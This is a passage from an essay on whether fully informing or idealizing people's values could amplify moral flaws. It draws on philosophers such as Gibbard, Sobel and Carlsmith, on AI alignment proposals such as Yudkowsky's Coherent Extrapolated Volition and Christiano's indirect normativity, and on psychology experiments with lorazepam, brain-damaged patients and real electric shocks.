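The official stays honest by refusing to think about boats. Full information removes that safeguard by definition, as it would any safeguard that depends on keeping something out of mind. This is a real case of amplification even if his weakness for money doesn't grow, because he loses the habit that kept it in check.

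Defenders of full information can fairly reply that he has pictured only some of the facts, and that he should also picture the residents. Doing so might well improve his values, as imagining things vividly often does. Joe Carlsmith, in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), gives the example of a man about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, who knows that the same money given to a malaria charity could be expected to save several lives. If he imagined those lives vividly, he would give the money away.

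But dying children are easier to picture than a $2 tax bill. The official can imagine his boat thoroughly in one evening. Spending ten minutes imagining each resident would take him more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work, and he would probably still remember the boat better. A procedure that makes everything vivid favors whatever is easy to picture, and the benefits of corruption are often concrete and nearby, while the harms are divided among many strangers. Gibbard's example therefore shows that vivid information can corrupt someone whose honesty depends on inattention, not that it corrupts people in general. It also shows that balancing the facts fairly is harder than it sounds.

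Railton's version has one advantage over Brandt's on this problem, because the informed official can recommend ignorance. If he has seen everything, still cares about the town, and knows that his ordinary self is weak, he would want his ordinary self to keep refusing and not to think about boats. The ordinary self, who has to act, then keeps the safeguard that the informed self has lost.

This works only if the informed official still cares about the town. If picturing the boat has changed what he ultimately wants, he will want the ordinary official to take the money and stop being squeamish about it. Railton requires the adviser to be free of errors about facts and about means to ends, and the informed official may meet that requirement. He may also have a bad reason for advising refusal, such as knowing that his ordinary self blushes when he lies and would get caught within a month. In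 that case, an enhancement that made the ordinary official a good liar would also lead his ideal adviser to tell him to take the money.

Railton could answer that he meant this as an account of the official's good, and that bribes may be good for some people. He treats morality separately. *Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* notes that he identifies it with social rationality, roughly what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally. The residents lose $100,000 between them and the official gains $20,000, so taking the bribe is wrong. That verdict is sensible, but it depends on counting the residents' interests, so extrapolating the official's values alone could not produce it. Railton also accepts that someone can know an act is wrong without having a reason of his own to avoid it.

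### Can anyone have all the facts in view?

The informed official had to choose how to picture the town. David Velleman argued in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that no such choice is neutral. People can represent a fact in words, images or figures, and from different points of view, and each representation may move them differently. The official could accurately think of "$100,000 of public money", of a pensioner opening her tax bill, or of a negligible $2. Brandt asks for an ideally vivid representation, but Velleman doubts that any single one would qualify. If he is right, an official with the facts fully in view would want to act honestly under some representations and dishonestly under others.

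In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel pointed out that some facts are about what an experience is like, and that having one experience can rule out having another. To compare all their possible first kisses, a person would have to know what each was like, but after they had sampled a few, none of the rest would feel like a first kiss. They could instead forget each life before sampling the next and recover all the memories at the end, but one mind would then have to hold thousands of incompatible lives together and compare them fairly. Sobel also worried that this mind might see an ordinary human life much as most people see life after a severe brain injury, and advise the original person against continuing it.

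Sobel was writing about well-being, but innocence raises a similar difficulty. Some people never consider stealing, and the experience needed to evaluate this safeguard may destroy it. An informed self who has vividly lived through ten thousand successful frauds has lost that innocence, and may find it hard to remember what it was like, let alone judge its value.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati asks who would compare the possible lives. Bold and timid people respond differently to the same facts, and a person who takes in enough new experience may change from one into the other. No character is neutral among all the possible lives. Rosati argues that even if someone could take in everything, an actual person would need a reason to accept the informed self as an authority on their own good. It may not be enough that the informed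 self knows more and was once that person. Don Loeb, in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), also doubts that one person could take in all the relevant lives and still provide a standard for the person they began as.

Sobel later wrote that all four critics assumed the point of idealizing was to give people a perfect forecast of their options. If no intelligible process could provide one, full-information accounts would be in trouble. He still thought these were the most plausible accounts of well-being. The four arguments imply that there may be no single informed person to consult, or that the actual person may not have to defer to the informed one. They don't imply that an informed person would behave worse. Both possibilities are as awkward for someone who hopes information will improve Ruth as for someone who fears it will corrupt her.

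### A coherent Caligula

Even if all these difficulties could be solved, full information would not improve the values of the ideally coherent Caligula, whom Gibbard and later Sharon Street discuss. He knows exactly what his victims' suffering is like, and that is why he wants it. He makes no mistakes about how to get it and has no second thoughts.

Caligula is harder to criticize than Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post, discusses Street's defense of this man. Suppose he happily schedules an agonizing operation for a Tuesday and then regrets it at midnight. Street observes that he is then in conflict with himself over time, because his earlier self planned for his Tuesday self to suffer. A demand for coherence could address that conflict, but Caligula has no such conflict,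 so more coherence would not change him.

Street accepts that such a Caligula would have reason to torture people and that everyone else would have excellent reason to stop him. She adds that anyone who imagines him in detail will find him quite unlike a human being.

Michael Smith disagrees. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he holds that what a person has reason to do is what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. Besides being fully informed, such a person tries to unify their desires by finding general desires that explain the particular ones and dropping those that don't fit. Smith thinks fully rational people would end up agreeing about what to do in any given situation. He imagines a successful criminal who believes he has reason to get rich no matter how much it harms others, and who sticks to this although nearly everyone disagrees. Smith calls the criminal intellectually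 arrogant because he treats his own opinion as privileged without good grounds. Smith also points to old moral disputes, such as the one over slavery, that people settled partly by argument.

Agreement about slavery is some evidence that argument can improve people, but the people who came to agree were ordinary human beings who already shared a good deal of sympathy. That agreement is weak evidence about Caligula, and Smith needs everyone to converge, including him. Smith does not treat convergence as guaranteed. He says that if it failed, there would turn out to be no reasons of the kind people think they have. So his reply at most entitles him to say that Caligula is making a mistake, which does not protect Caligula's victims.

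As usually told, the case does not show amplification either, because Caligula is coherent and cruel both at the start and at the end. An ordinary bully is a more worrying case. He enjoys humiliating five of his colleagues but feels sorry for the sixth, whom he leaves alone. If he unifies his desires, he might notice that the other five suffer just as the sixth does, and pity them all. Or he might decide that his pity for the sixth doesn't fit with his other desires, and get rid of it. Either change would make his desires more coherent, but the second would add a victim. Resolving his ambivalence by looking for the desire that fits best favors the kind of desire he has most of, which is the desire to humiliate people.

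### Why would a subjectivist idealize?

Subjectivists think that a person's desires make things good for them. David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) explains why they cannot just add that a properly idealized bully would be more empathetic. If subjectivists rely on actual desires, they have a clear rationale but get absurd results, because people want all kinds of things that hurt them. If they rely on idealized desires, the results improve, but the rationale is less clear. We charge a watch's battery because there is a correct time for the watch to show. The obvious reason to idealize desires is similarly that there is an independent right answer for them to track, and subjectivists deny that there is one. Enoch suspects that they start with actual desires and then patch the theory wherever it gives bad answers.

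Sobel replies that a desire based on a false picture of its object is not really a desire for that object, so subjectivists have their own reason to ask for information. He adds that someone who wanted to rig the answers would not choose a fully informed judge, because it is so hard to know what such a judge would want. Enoch concedes that his objection is weaker against people who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value, as many subjectivists do.

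Sobel's defense seems good, but it supports giving people information about their options and little else. The bully's picture of humiliation may be accurate, and its accuracy gives no grounds for making him kinder, calmer or less vain. Someone who adds those traits to make the result come out well is relying on a prior view about how people should treat each other, as Enoch suspected. Having such a view is fine, but the bully's improvement then comes from it rather than from anything he would have learned.

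### The galaxy-sized self

Before he wrote *On the Limits of Idealized Values*, Carlsmith's best guess about ethics was roughly this theory, so his criticism of it is unusually sympathetic. He begins by showing how strange a fully informed person would be. A human brain cannot hold all the facts, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its ideal world, in which patterns of light bounce between vast numbers of tiny mirrored machines. It isn't conscious, and the being can't explain its appeal, except to say that it is a little like happiness, or perhaps abstract jazz. Carlsmith could create this world or one full of happy puppies, and the being tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

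He hesitates, unsure whether he should. The being may have seen something precious, or it may have gone badly wrong, and on the view Carlsmith is examining, no independent truth settles which. The thought experiment leaves open whether the being is wicked, but it shows that an ordinary person might be unable to tell a much wiser self from a corrupted one, and so might have good reason to remain somewhat reluctant to defer to it.

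Carlsmith then asks how to tell insight from mind-hacking. He imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. Full information seems to require reading it, but he considers the conversion brainwashing, even though he would call it a revelation afterwards. It doesn't seem enough to test whether the same method would have worked for any conclusion, as it would for an orator who can convince people of anything. People's attachment to whichever town they grew up in would fail that test, though few would call it brainwashing, and the novel would pass because it persuades through its content.

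Exposure to accurate material would probably make the altruist, like Gibbard's official, behave worse. These two cases don't show how often this happens outside thought experiments. Few books are as powerful as this one, and a reader might resist its influence by reading others.

The order in which someone learns things might matter too. Suppose the official spends a week with a family clearing out a flooded basement and a week on a friend's boat. With invented weights, the basement counts 6 points towards refusing the bribe and the boat counts 5 towards taking it, but whichever comes second counts only half, because by then he has partly made up his mind. He refuses the bribe by 6 to 2.5 if the basement comes first and takes it by 5 to 3 if the boat does, even though he ends up with the same information. Carlsmith thinks real values often form in this accidental way, and that more knowledge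 might not remove the accidents.

People could choose their own procedure, since they presumably have views about which books to trust and how to resolve their conflicts, but Carlsmith objects that this gives those views too much power over everything else they care about. In one of his examples, Harriet sadistically wants a co-worker to suffer but wishes she didn't. Most philosophers would idealize her by removing the sadism. But both attitudes are desires, and it isn't obvious why a desire about desires should take priority. The answer seems obvious only because Harriet's higher-order wish is the nicer of the two, which wouldn't be true of Ruth if she despised herself for hesitating.

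Carlsmith suggests that people may also reasonably judge a procedure by its results. If a procedure they like turns out to take away something they cherish, they can count that against the procedure. This would let Ruth, in that case, count her unease against the procedure, but it would let Harriet defend her sadism in the same way. Asking which procedure a person's idealized self would approve of doesn't help either. A person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might happily approve of the brainwashing because it led to caring about paperclips.

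Carlsmith hopes that many reasonable procedures would agree on rejecting certain things, such as torturing cats, even if they disagreed about much else. Where they disagree, he thinks people have to choose for themselves, and can treat their possible future selves as advisers whose advice they may refuse. He mentions a friend who worried that his own idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* novels. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self's values. This is reassuring for the friend, who is appalled by Voldemort, but the official could use the same freedom to reject an idealized self who told him to leave the builder's money alone.

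### When there are several answers, someone picks one

Only a few of these arguments describe amplification, where information makes a person worse. Gibbard's official and the reader of the egoist novel lose something that had restrained them, and the bully may lose his pity if he cares too much about consistency. Information leaves Caligula's flaw in place without making it worse. The arguments from Velleman, Sobel, Rosati and Loeb, and Carlsmith's points about order and the choice of procedure, show at most that the result is indeterminate or lacks authority.

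Indeterminacy can still do harm, because someone has to choose among the permitted answers. If there were ten equally respectable ways to fully inform the official, and nine left him honest while one led him to take the bribe, choosing at random would carry a one in ten risk. If he can see the results before he chooses, and he already rather wants the boat, he may be almost certain to choose the one that leads to the bribe. Idealizing in small steps, with the actual person approving each one, might keep his values from becoming too strange, but it would also give him many more chances to choose a step towards taking the bribe.

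## How do AI proposals extrapolate a person's wishes?

A procedure that improves someone's values in steps needs a rule for choosing them. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposes such a rule for the whole of humanity. A very powerful AI would model people's minds, predict how they would develop, and act where the predicted wishes agreed. The effect on a moral flaw is easiest to see by following one mind through the procedure before adding the others. Other people's claims are still the standard for what counts as a flaw.

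### Fred and the diamond

Yudkowsky's usual example is a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he guesses that it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B. As with the orange juice and the lemonade, Fred lacks a single fact, so Yudkowsky says that his "volition" is for box B. To work out a volition, an AI needs a definite procedure that uses facts about Fred's brain to predict what he would want. Calling something a volition-extrapolating procedure doesn't make it one. Yudkowsky points out that the name could be given to a program that simulates replacing Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves.

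CEV makes three main changes to a single mind. "Knew more" corrects factual mistakes, such as Fred's mistake about the boxes. It can also change moral opinions. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky imagines a man, Bob, who is wrong about his own morality because he falsely believes that fetuses are aware of the outside world. "Thought faster" covers thinking both longer and better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a method that uses three ropes and a teddy bear. "Were more the people we wished we were" covers people's wishes about themselves, such as wanting to be less spiteful.

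Yudkowsky also suggests three rough measures of how far an AI can rely on the extrapolated volition. Spread is how unpredictable the volition is, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is how much it contradicts itself, as when Fred would not want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present Fred. He would readily agree with it at a short distance, need a long education before agreeing at a medium distance, and find it incomprehensible at a long distance.

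Yudkowsky thinks that people who help their friends should extrapolate only a little beyond what those friends currently want, because humans extrapolate badly and are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. He would let an AI extrapolate further, which it would have to do to correct a flaw that the person currently defends.

### Fred and Steve

Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who decides to murder Steve and says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalization. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Such beings are a myth of Fred's home islands, but the AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years even after he learned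 this. It then works out that if Fred hated less, he would give up the murder and be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, and he classes this as a medium-distance result.

The step "were more the people we wished we were" removes Fred's wish to harm Steve. Knowing more might not be enough, because proof that Steve had never hurt anyone would refute only Fred's excuse, and he could find another. Thinking faster might help him find it sooner. Steve is safe because Fred disapproves of his own hatred, so the AI has a reason to work out what Fred would want if he hated less.

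Yudkowsky says he would not murder Steve for Fred in any case. He asks only whether the murder would count as helping Fred, and his answer depends entirely on facts about Fred.

Suppose instead that Fred hates Steve just as much but admires people who settle their scores. He doesn't need to tell himself that killing Steve would protect others. Picturing the killing makes him feel sick, and he despises himself for feeling that way, as Ruth might have despised herself for hesitating. "Knew more" could give this Fred Steve's address and working hours. "Thought faster" could replace an elaborate murder plan with a simple one, as it did in the banana example. "Were more the people we wished we were" would remove the nausea, since the man Fred wishes he were wouldn't feel it. CEV also has a rule that a person's volition should include only the desires the person would want included. Fred would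 keep the hatred and lose the nausea, which would make him more dangerous than before.

But an extrapolated Fred would know more about Steve, and might come to like him or simply get bored with hating him. He might also realize that he admires courage, and that ambushing a man on his way home takes little courage. The procedure doesn't guarantee any of this, because the outcome depends on Fred's psychology.

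The AI would get no warning from measuring spread, muddle and distance either. The proud Fred already agrees with his wish to kill Steve, so its distance is short. He has wanted it for years, so its spread is small, and once the nausea has gone there is little muddle. The ashamed Fred's mercy is harder to establish, because it conflicts with what he has decided and he would need a lot of persuading to accept it. The measures show how confidently an AI can say that a wish is really Fred's. The wishes of Aristotle's vicious person, who stands by his choices without regret, would show very little spread, muddle or distance.

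### Who decides what counts as wiser?

To extrapolate the proud Fred toward wisdom, an AI would need a definition of wisdom. When a reader asked about people becoming "wise enough", Yudkowsky replied that the AI can learn what counts as wiser only from people's own judgments of wisdom. It can't start with the definition a wiser Fred would choose, because it would already need a definition to predict him. The extrapolation has to climb "from the foothills of your current self", so the AI can first work out which definition Fred would choose if he knew more and thought faster. It can then use that definition to predict a wiser Fred, work out which better definition he would choose, and repeat this until the definition settles.

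This avoids the circularity by putting knowledge and speed of thought first, which assumes that an AI could add those without any view about wisdom. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later restatement, concedes that even "know more" seems complicated and value-laden. For Fred, though, the starting point is the bigger problem. If he thinks that wisdom means seeing through sentimentality, making him wiser by that definition will lead him to see through more of it, and he may give a stricter definition the next time. After several rounds, his answers could settle on killing Steve.

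The order of the changes can also matter. Suppose a third Fred wants to hate less and to be less soft. If the AI reduces his hatred first, the calmer Fred may not see why he wanted to be less soft. If it makes him less soft first, he may decide that his wish to hate less was just more softness. Yudkowsky would let designers try a second order if the first gave no coherent answer, but they could judge the answer only by its coherence, and both of these Freds are coherent. The restriction makes sense because designers who kept trying orders until they liked the answer would be imposing their own values.

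Yudkowsky also considers a proposal to extrapolate people's compassion and leave out their hatred. He replies that anyone who proposes this has already judged compassion to be better, and that the AI will extrapolate that judgment along with everything else. This works for people who make that judgment, but the proud Fred doesn't, so in his case the judgment has to come from other people.

### Extrapolating people together

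CEV takes other people's influence into account. Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate the person someone would become "alone in a padded cell", partly because real people influence each other and partly because some of that influence makes them nicer. Fred's friends might talk him out of the murder or encourage him to commit it. The people Huck Finn grew up with taught him that helping Jim was theft. Yudkowsky says that CEV might exclude some social influences as not worth extrapolating, but the same people would make that judgment.

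Yudkowsky accepts that giving each person their own extrapolated wish might be a good final arrangement, but he rejects it as a starting point. A collective procedure could later switch to individual ones, but individual procedures could not switch back, so the designers would have to get the rules between individuals right for all time at the first attempt. He also worries that an AI that extrapolated only what is in a six-month-old's mind might produce a very powerful baby, because the baby has no plan to become an adult. A man without pity poses the same problem, because his mind may contain nothing from which the AI could extrapolate pity.

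Once the extrapolation includes other people, Steve's wish to live counts too, and few people strongly want him dead. Yudkowsky also argues that hatreds tend to cancel out. Catholics in Belfast hate Protestants and Protestants hate Catholics, but Gandhi loves everyone, so his wishes add to those of people like him. This argument works if the hatreds are mutual and about equally strong. But if ninety people in a village of a hundred hate the other ten, their hatreds add up too.

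Yudkowsky's rules for combining wishes favor people who have made up their minds. A minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%. Suppose most people feel uneasy about how cruelly their country treats prisoners but also rather enjoy seeing them punished. Their unease would count for less because they are torn, and a minority who wholeheartedly approved of the cruelty might outweigh it. CEV partly guards against this by making it easier to block an action than to start one. Within two days of writing the essay, Yudkowsky had also demoted these rules to possible later additions. But any method that gives more weight to unmuddled wishes will tend to discount hesitations.

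Yudkowsky admits that humanity's extrapolated wishes might turn out to be selfish. He doubts that as few as 20% of people care about being nice, but he calls his own evidence worthless. A selfish majority would not vote to hurt itself, but it might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. He refuses to forbid this in advance because he thinks designers who fixed the outcome would in effect be taking over the world. They could still switch the AI off, or appoint a "Last Judge" to approve the result.

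Arbital adds a fallback in which the AI also extrapolates the people who contributed to the project. If the extrapolated contributors would reject everyone's CEV, the AI would run the extrapolation again, leaving out any part of a person that would act with no concern for others if it had unchecked power. This would probably exclude the proud Fred's hatred, however much he valued it. But the AI would run this second extrapolation only if the contributors' extrapolated values were decent enough to object to the first.

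### A simulated person with unlimited computing power

Yudkowsky describes the central operation of CEV as "something complicated". In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Christiano tried to specify a goal of this kind precisely. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a goal by describing a process that would find it. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives Christiano's plain version, in which the value of a possible world is how good he would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection.

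In his 2012 proposal, Christiano defines a person as the program that best explains detailed data from their brain. He then imagines this simulated person in a virtual environment with unlimited computing power, where they can think for as long as they like. Whatever they finally decide is valuable becomes the AI's goal. The AI only has to make good guesses about how the simulation would end, not run it. Christiano thought this was the first precisely stated goal that would not obviously lead to something terrible, but he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

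Christiano's proposal lets the simulated person choose their own improvements, if any, and does not require them to become who they wished they were. Christiano announced the idea in *formalizing value extrapolation* (2012), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. One reader compared the setting to being kidnapped and kept in a box until one answered a moral question. After ten years, the reader suggested, the prisoner might be mentally ill or might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person would probably begin by creating very pleasant surroundings and a community of collaborators, made of copies of themselves or simulations of others. The reader then worried that someone might create an attractive companion and put off the moral question indefinitely.

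A community helps less if one person picks its members. Ruth, who wants her father's savings, could leave out her brother. Christiano also says that he might care less, or differently, about people in hypothetical situations once he found himself in one. Someone who felt that way and created colleagues would have complete power over them while being unsure how much they mattered, which is dangerous if that person has a cruel streak.

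Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, objected that even an ideal environment could twist people in unforeseeable ways. He argued that people should not define human values as whatever the process produces, since they can already describe ways for it to fail. The reply was that the simulated people could think of the same dangers and guard against them, for instance by isolating part of the process and watching it from outside. Armstrong answered that they might think of the dangers too late, after altering themselves. He is surely right that this could happen, since someone who began by removing their own unease would have lost one of the things that might have made them check for such dangers.

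In *extrapolating values without outsourcing* (2012), Mitchell Porter objects that Christiano leaves the extrapolation itself unspecified and asks simulated people to do it. Porter would prefer that researchers learn how humans make decisions and then idealize that process by its own standards. This would be more informative, but if they applied it to the proud Fred alone, they would still be relying on his own standards.

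### Would reflective people agree?

If reflection led nearly everyone to the same decent values, it would hardly matter whose wishes an AI extrapolated. Fred, for example, would outgrow his pride in his hatred. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill circulated drafts of their Forethought essay on convergence and found that a surprising number of readers expected that, under the right conditions, even a world dictator would work out what was good and then want to do it.

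Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree, because they think present moral agreement is weak evidence that people would still agree after long reflection. People with very different values all want health and wealth, which are useful for almost anything. People also have reasons to conform. In 1890, for example, the president of the Mormon church announced a revelation against polygamy after intense pressure from the US government. And hardly anyone has reflected for long so far, so small differences could still grow. Two people who walk from the same spot in directions one degree apart are 17 centimeters apart after 10 meters, but nearly 3 kilometers apart after 100 miles.

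The analogy assumes that nothing brings the walkers back together. Two people walking down into the same valley get closer, and human nature or moral truth might work like the valley. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith calls this convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He applies one of Yudkowsky's arguments about AI to humans. A mind with false beliefs makes bad predictions and can learn from them, but its values don't get corrected in the same way. An AI that sorted out its conflicting goals could therefore end up wanting almost anything. Human minds are full of conflicting goals too. People's values start out closer to each other's than to an AI's, but nobody has shown that they start close enough to converge.

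Carlsmith gives the example of classical and negative utilitarians. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians care about reducing suffering. The two groups have similar backgrounds and ways of thinking, and even read the same blogs. But with enough power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty.

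How much a failure to converge matters depends on how much agreement is needed. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that the best futures are a narrow target. If they are right, two people who disagree only about which kind of pleasure is best could each think the other's ideal future loses most of the possible value. But both could still tell Fred to leave Steve alone. A failure to converge also does not by itself amplify anyone's flaws. Carlsmith expects that plenty of people with absolute power would do far better than an AI that cared only about paperclips.

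Other wrongs may be harder for reflection to correct than a murder. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that much past moral progress happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and argued their case. Chickens can't do this, and artificial minds designed to enjoy servitude wouldn't. They would also have no vote in CEV, so their treatment would depend on how much the voters cared about them.

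Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade. Most people might be content with a pleasant life in the Milky Way and let a minority with more demanding ideals use the distant galaxies. That minority could pay others to stop mistreating animals. But bargaining can also reward malice. Arbital reports Thomas Cederborg's objection to a scheme in which a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if bargaining fails. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell would be 100 times as bad as a heaven would be good. Without a deal, the expected value for everyone else is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing. The 1% are no crueler than before the bargaining, but their cruelty now lets them demand all the resources in return for leaving everyone else alone. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules the scheme out.

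### Doing without an endpoint

Carlsmith suggests thinking more about the balance of power and less about whose values would be safe with absolute power. At present Steve's life depends partly on the police, the neighbors and the lock on his door, not on what Fred would want after a thousand years of thought. Carlsmith adds that a balance of power among agents who all cared nothing for Steve would not protect him, so decent people still need some power.

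Unlike CEV, *Positive Alignment* aims at people's flourishing now and doesn't assume that their extrapolated wishes have a coherent endpoint. It says that users should choose the goals and be able to authorize an AI to help bring their everyday actions into line with their higher goals. The ashamed Fred could ask for help with his hatred tonight. The proud Fred could ask for help getting over his nausea, since that is his higher goal. *Positive Alignment* also says that an AI should remain safe and shouldn't satisfy every preference, so the AI would presumably refuse to help with the murder, but its refusal would have to come from limits other than Fred's own goals.

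*Position* puts such limits first. Under its rule of lawfulness, an AI should not help with fraud, bribery or intimidation, even where local people consider them normal. *Position* also cautions against relying on standards that people negotiate among themselves, because people with bad values can write those values into the agreement. A fixed rule would keep the AI from helping either Fred kill Steve. It would be less effective against the proud Fred's other requests, since asking for help to feel less squeamish is not unlawful.

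## What happens when hesitation is reduced in experiments?

The proud Fred, who wants to kill Steve and is ashamed of feeling sick about it, could try a sedative instead of an AI to make himself less squeamish. Psychologists have given volunteers drugs that reduce anxiety, or that change how much they mind hurting someone, and compared their choices with choices made on a placebo. Others have studied patients whose brain injuries blunted their feelings for other people. If hesitation is a safeguard, people who lose some of it should become more willing to hurt someone for their own gain, which is the flaw that matters most in these experiments.

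The reluctance to hurt people affects the body even when nobody can get hurt. In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Fiery Cushman and colleagues had volunteers simulate violence, such as by firing a fake gun at the experimenter. The volunteers knew this was harmless, but their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of stress, more than when they watched the acts or made equally strenuous nonviolent movements. A feeling that responds to the act itself might keep someone like Ruth from taking her father's money even when she has told herself he will never miss it. It might also make a nurse flinch from giving an injection.

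### Willingness to harm on lorazepam

Much of this research uses trolley dilemmas. In one version, a runaway boxcar is about to hit five people, and the only way to stop it is to push someone off a bridge into its path. In another, the boxcar can be turned onto a track where it will hit one person instead. Researchers call pushing the person a "personal" harm, because it is direct and physical, and turning the boxcar an "impersonal" one.

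In *A Dose of Ruthlessness* (2013), Perkins, Leonard and colleagues tested lorazepam, a common anti-anxiety drug, on 40 healthy volunteers at doses of 1 and 2 milligrams. The higher the dose, the more willing volunteers were to harm someone in personal dilemmas, whether to save lives or for selfish reasons. Their answers to impersonal and non-moral dilemmas did not change significantly. Lorazepam also makes people drowsy, but it slowed answers equally in all three kinds of dilemma, so sedation probably does not explain the result. Perkins and colleagues conclude that anxiety holds people back from harming others, whatever their motive.

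Martinez, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm*, repeated part of this experiment with 41 volunteers, who took half a milligram of lorazepam on one day and a placebo on another. They endorsed harm in 40% of the personal dilemmas on lorazepam, compared with 34% on the placebo. However, the harm would save a larger number of people in all of these dilemmas, so the experiment could not test whether lorazepam makes people more selfish.

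In a second experiment, Martinez and colleagues asked 31 people about each harmful act twice, once as something they might do themselves and once as something other people might do. Lorazepam raised the share of acts that volunteers thought permissible for themselves from 40% to 48%, but barely changed the share they thought permissible for others. This fits the idea that the drug weakens a check on people's own conduct without changing their principles. The details fit less well, because about two-thirds of the rise came from impersonal dilemmas, where Perkins and colleagues had found no effect. In the first experiment, answers to impersonal dilemmas had moved about as far in the opposite direction. Neither change in the impersonal dilemmas was statistically significant, and with only five of them per session, both may be noise.

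A larger trial found no overall effect. In *Acute lorazepam administration does not significantly affect moral attitudes or judgments*, Martinez, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave 81 volunteers half a milligram of lorazepam on one day and a placebo on another, and showed them short animations of people hurting or helping each other. On a scale from −7 (very blameworthy) to 7 (very praiseworthy), they rated hurting at −5.2 on lorazepam and −5.1 on the placebo. Volunteers who scored high on tests of moral attitudes while on the placebo tended to score lower on lorazepam. This isn't necessarily a drug effect, because people with an unusually high score on an unreliable test usually score closer to average on another day, and on the test of unconscious attitudes the two days' scores were almost unrelated.

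The 2025 trial doesn't refute Perkins and colleagues, because its volunteers took a lower dose and judged other people's acts. But the evidence that lorazepam makes people more willing to hurt others for selfish reasons still comes mainly from 40 people answering hypothetical questions. Calming people also doesn't always make them more ruthless. Martinez and colleagues (2024) describe research in which propranolol, a heart drug that lowers physical arousal, made people less willing to endorse sacrifices.

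### Concern for five people or indifference to one?

Suppose two people say they would push the man off the bridge. One is horrified at the thought but can't bear to let five people die. The other doesn't much mind killing him. Researchers call both answers "utilitarian", though only the first person seems to care about the five people on the tracks.

In 2015, Guy Kahane and colleagues found that people who endorsed more sacrifices showed no greater concern for the general good in other ways. They tended to give less to charity and to have more psychopathic traits. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues also found that people with more psychopathic traits were more willing to harm others across 48 dilemmas, as PsyPost's *New scientific findings provide a deeper understanding* describes. Refusing to push the man need not involve concern for him either. In PsyPost's *Researchers observe a surprising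 moral tendency among impulsive psychopaths*, researchers suggest that impulsive patients may reject such an act because it immediately feels "too hot".

*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) studied six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps to produce feelings such as compassion and guilt. It compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 people with brain damage elsewhere. In 13 hard personal dilemmas, such as whether to smother one's baby to save a group of people, the patients' odds of endorsing the harm were 4.7 times those of the healthy group. An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance of endorsing the harm to 82%. But in eight easier dilemmas where the harm would save nobody, such as whether to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring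 for it, all six patients refused every time.

Judging by their answers, then, the patients had not become willing to do whatever suited them. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that they relied on rules they still knew, such as that one should save as many people as possible and shouldn't hurt others. If so, explicit principles can partly replace a lost feeling, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to enhance people's reasoning. However, the patients were injured as adults, so they had learned the rules while they still had the feelings. The result also differs from that of Perkins and colleagues, who found that lorazepam did increase people's willingness to do selfish harm.

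Other researchers have confirmed that patients with this kind of damage endorse more sacrifices. The review *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* cites two more such studies. It also reports that healthy people whose skin shows a stronger emotional response to a dilemma are less likely to endorse the harm, while these patients endorse it without first showing that response. By contrast, *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, showed more emotional arousal than healthy people and approved of fewer sacrifices.

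### Real shocks for real money

People's answers to hypothetical dilemmas about trains may not predict what they would do. In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues asked people to choose between money for themselves and sparing someone else pain. Participants were more self-serving when the money and pain were real than when both were imagined.

Medical Xpress' *Most people would rather harm themselves than others for profit* (2014) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Molly Crockett and colleagues measured such choices in more detail. They paired 160 people anonymously, and one person in each pair, the decider, made about 150 choices between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The decider always got the money, but in half the choices the other person would get the shocks. The experimenters matched the mildly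 painful shocks to each person's pain threshold. They carried out one of the choices at the end and kept all the decisions secret.

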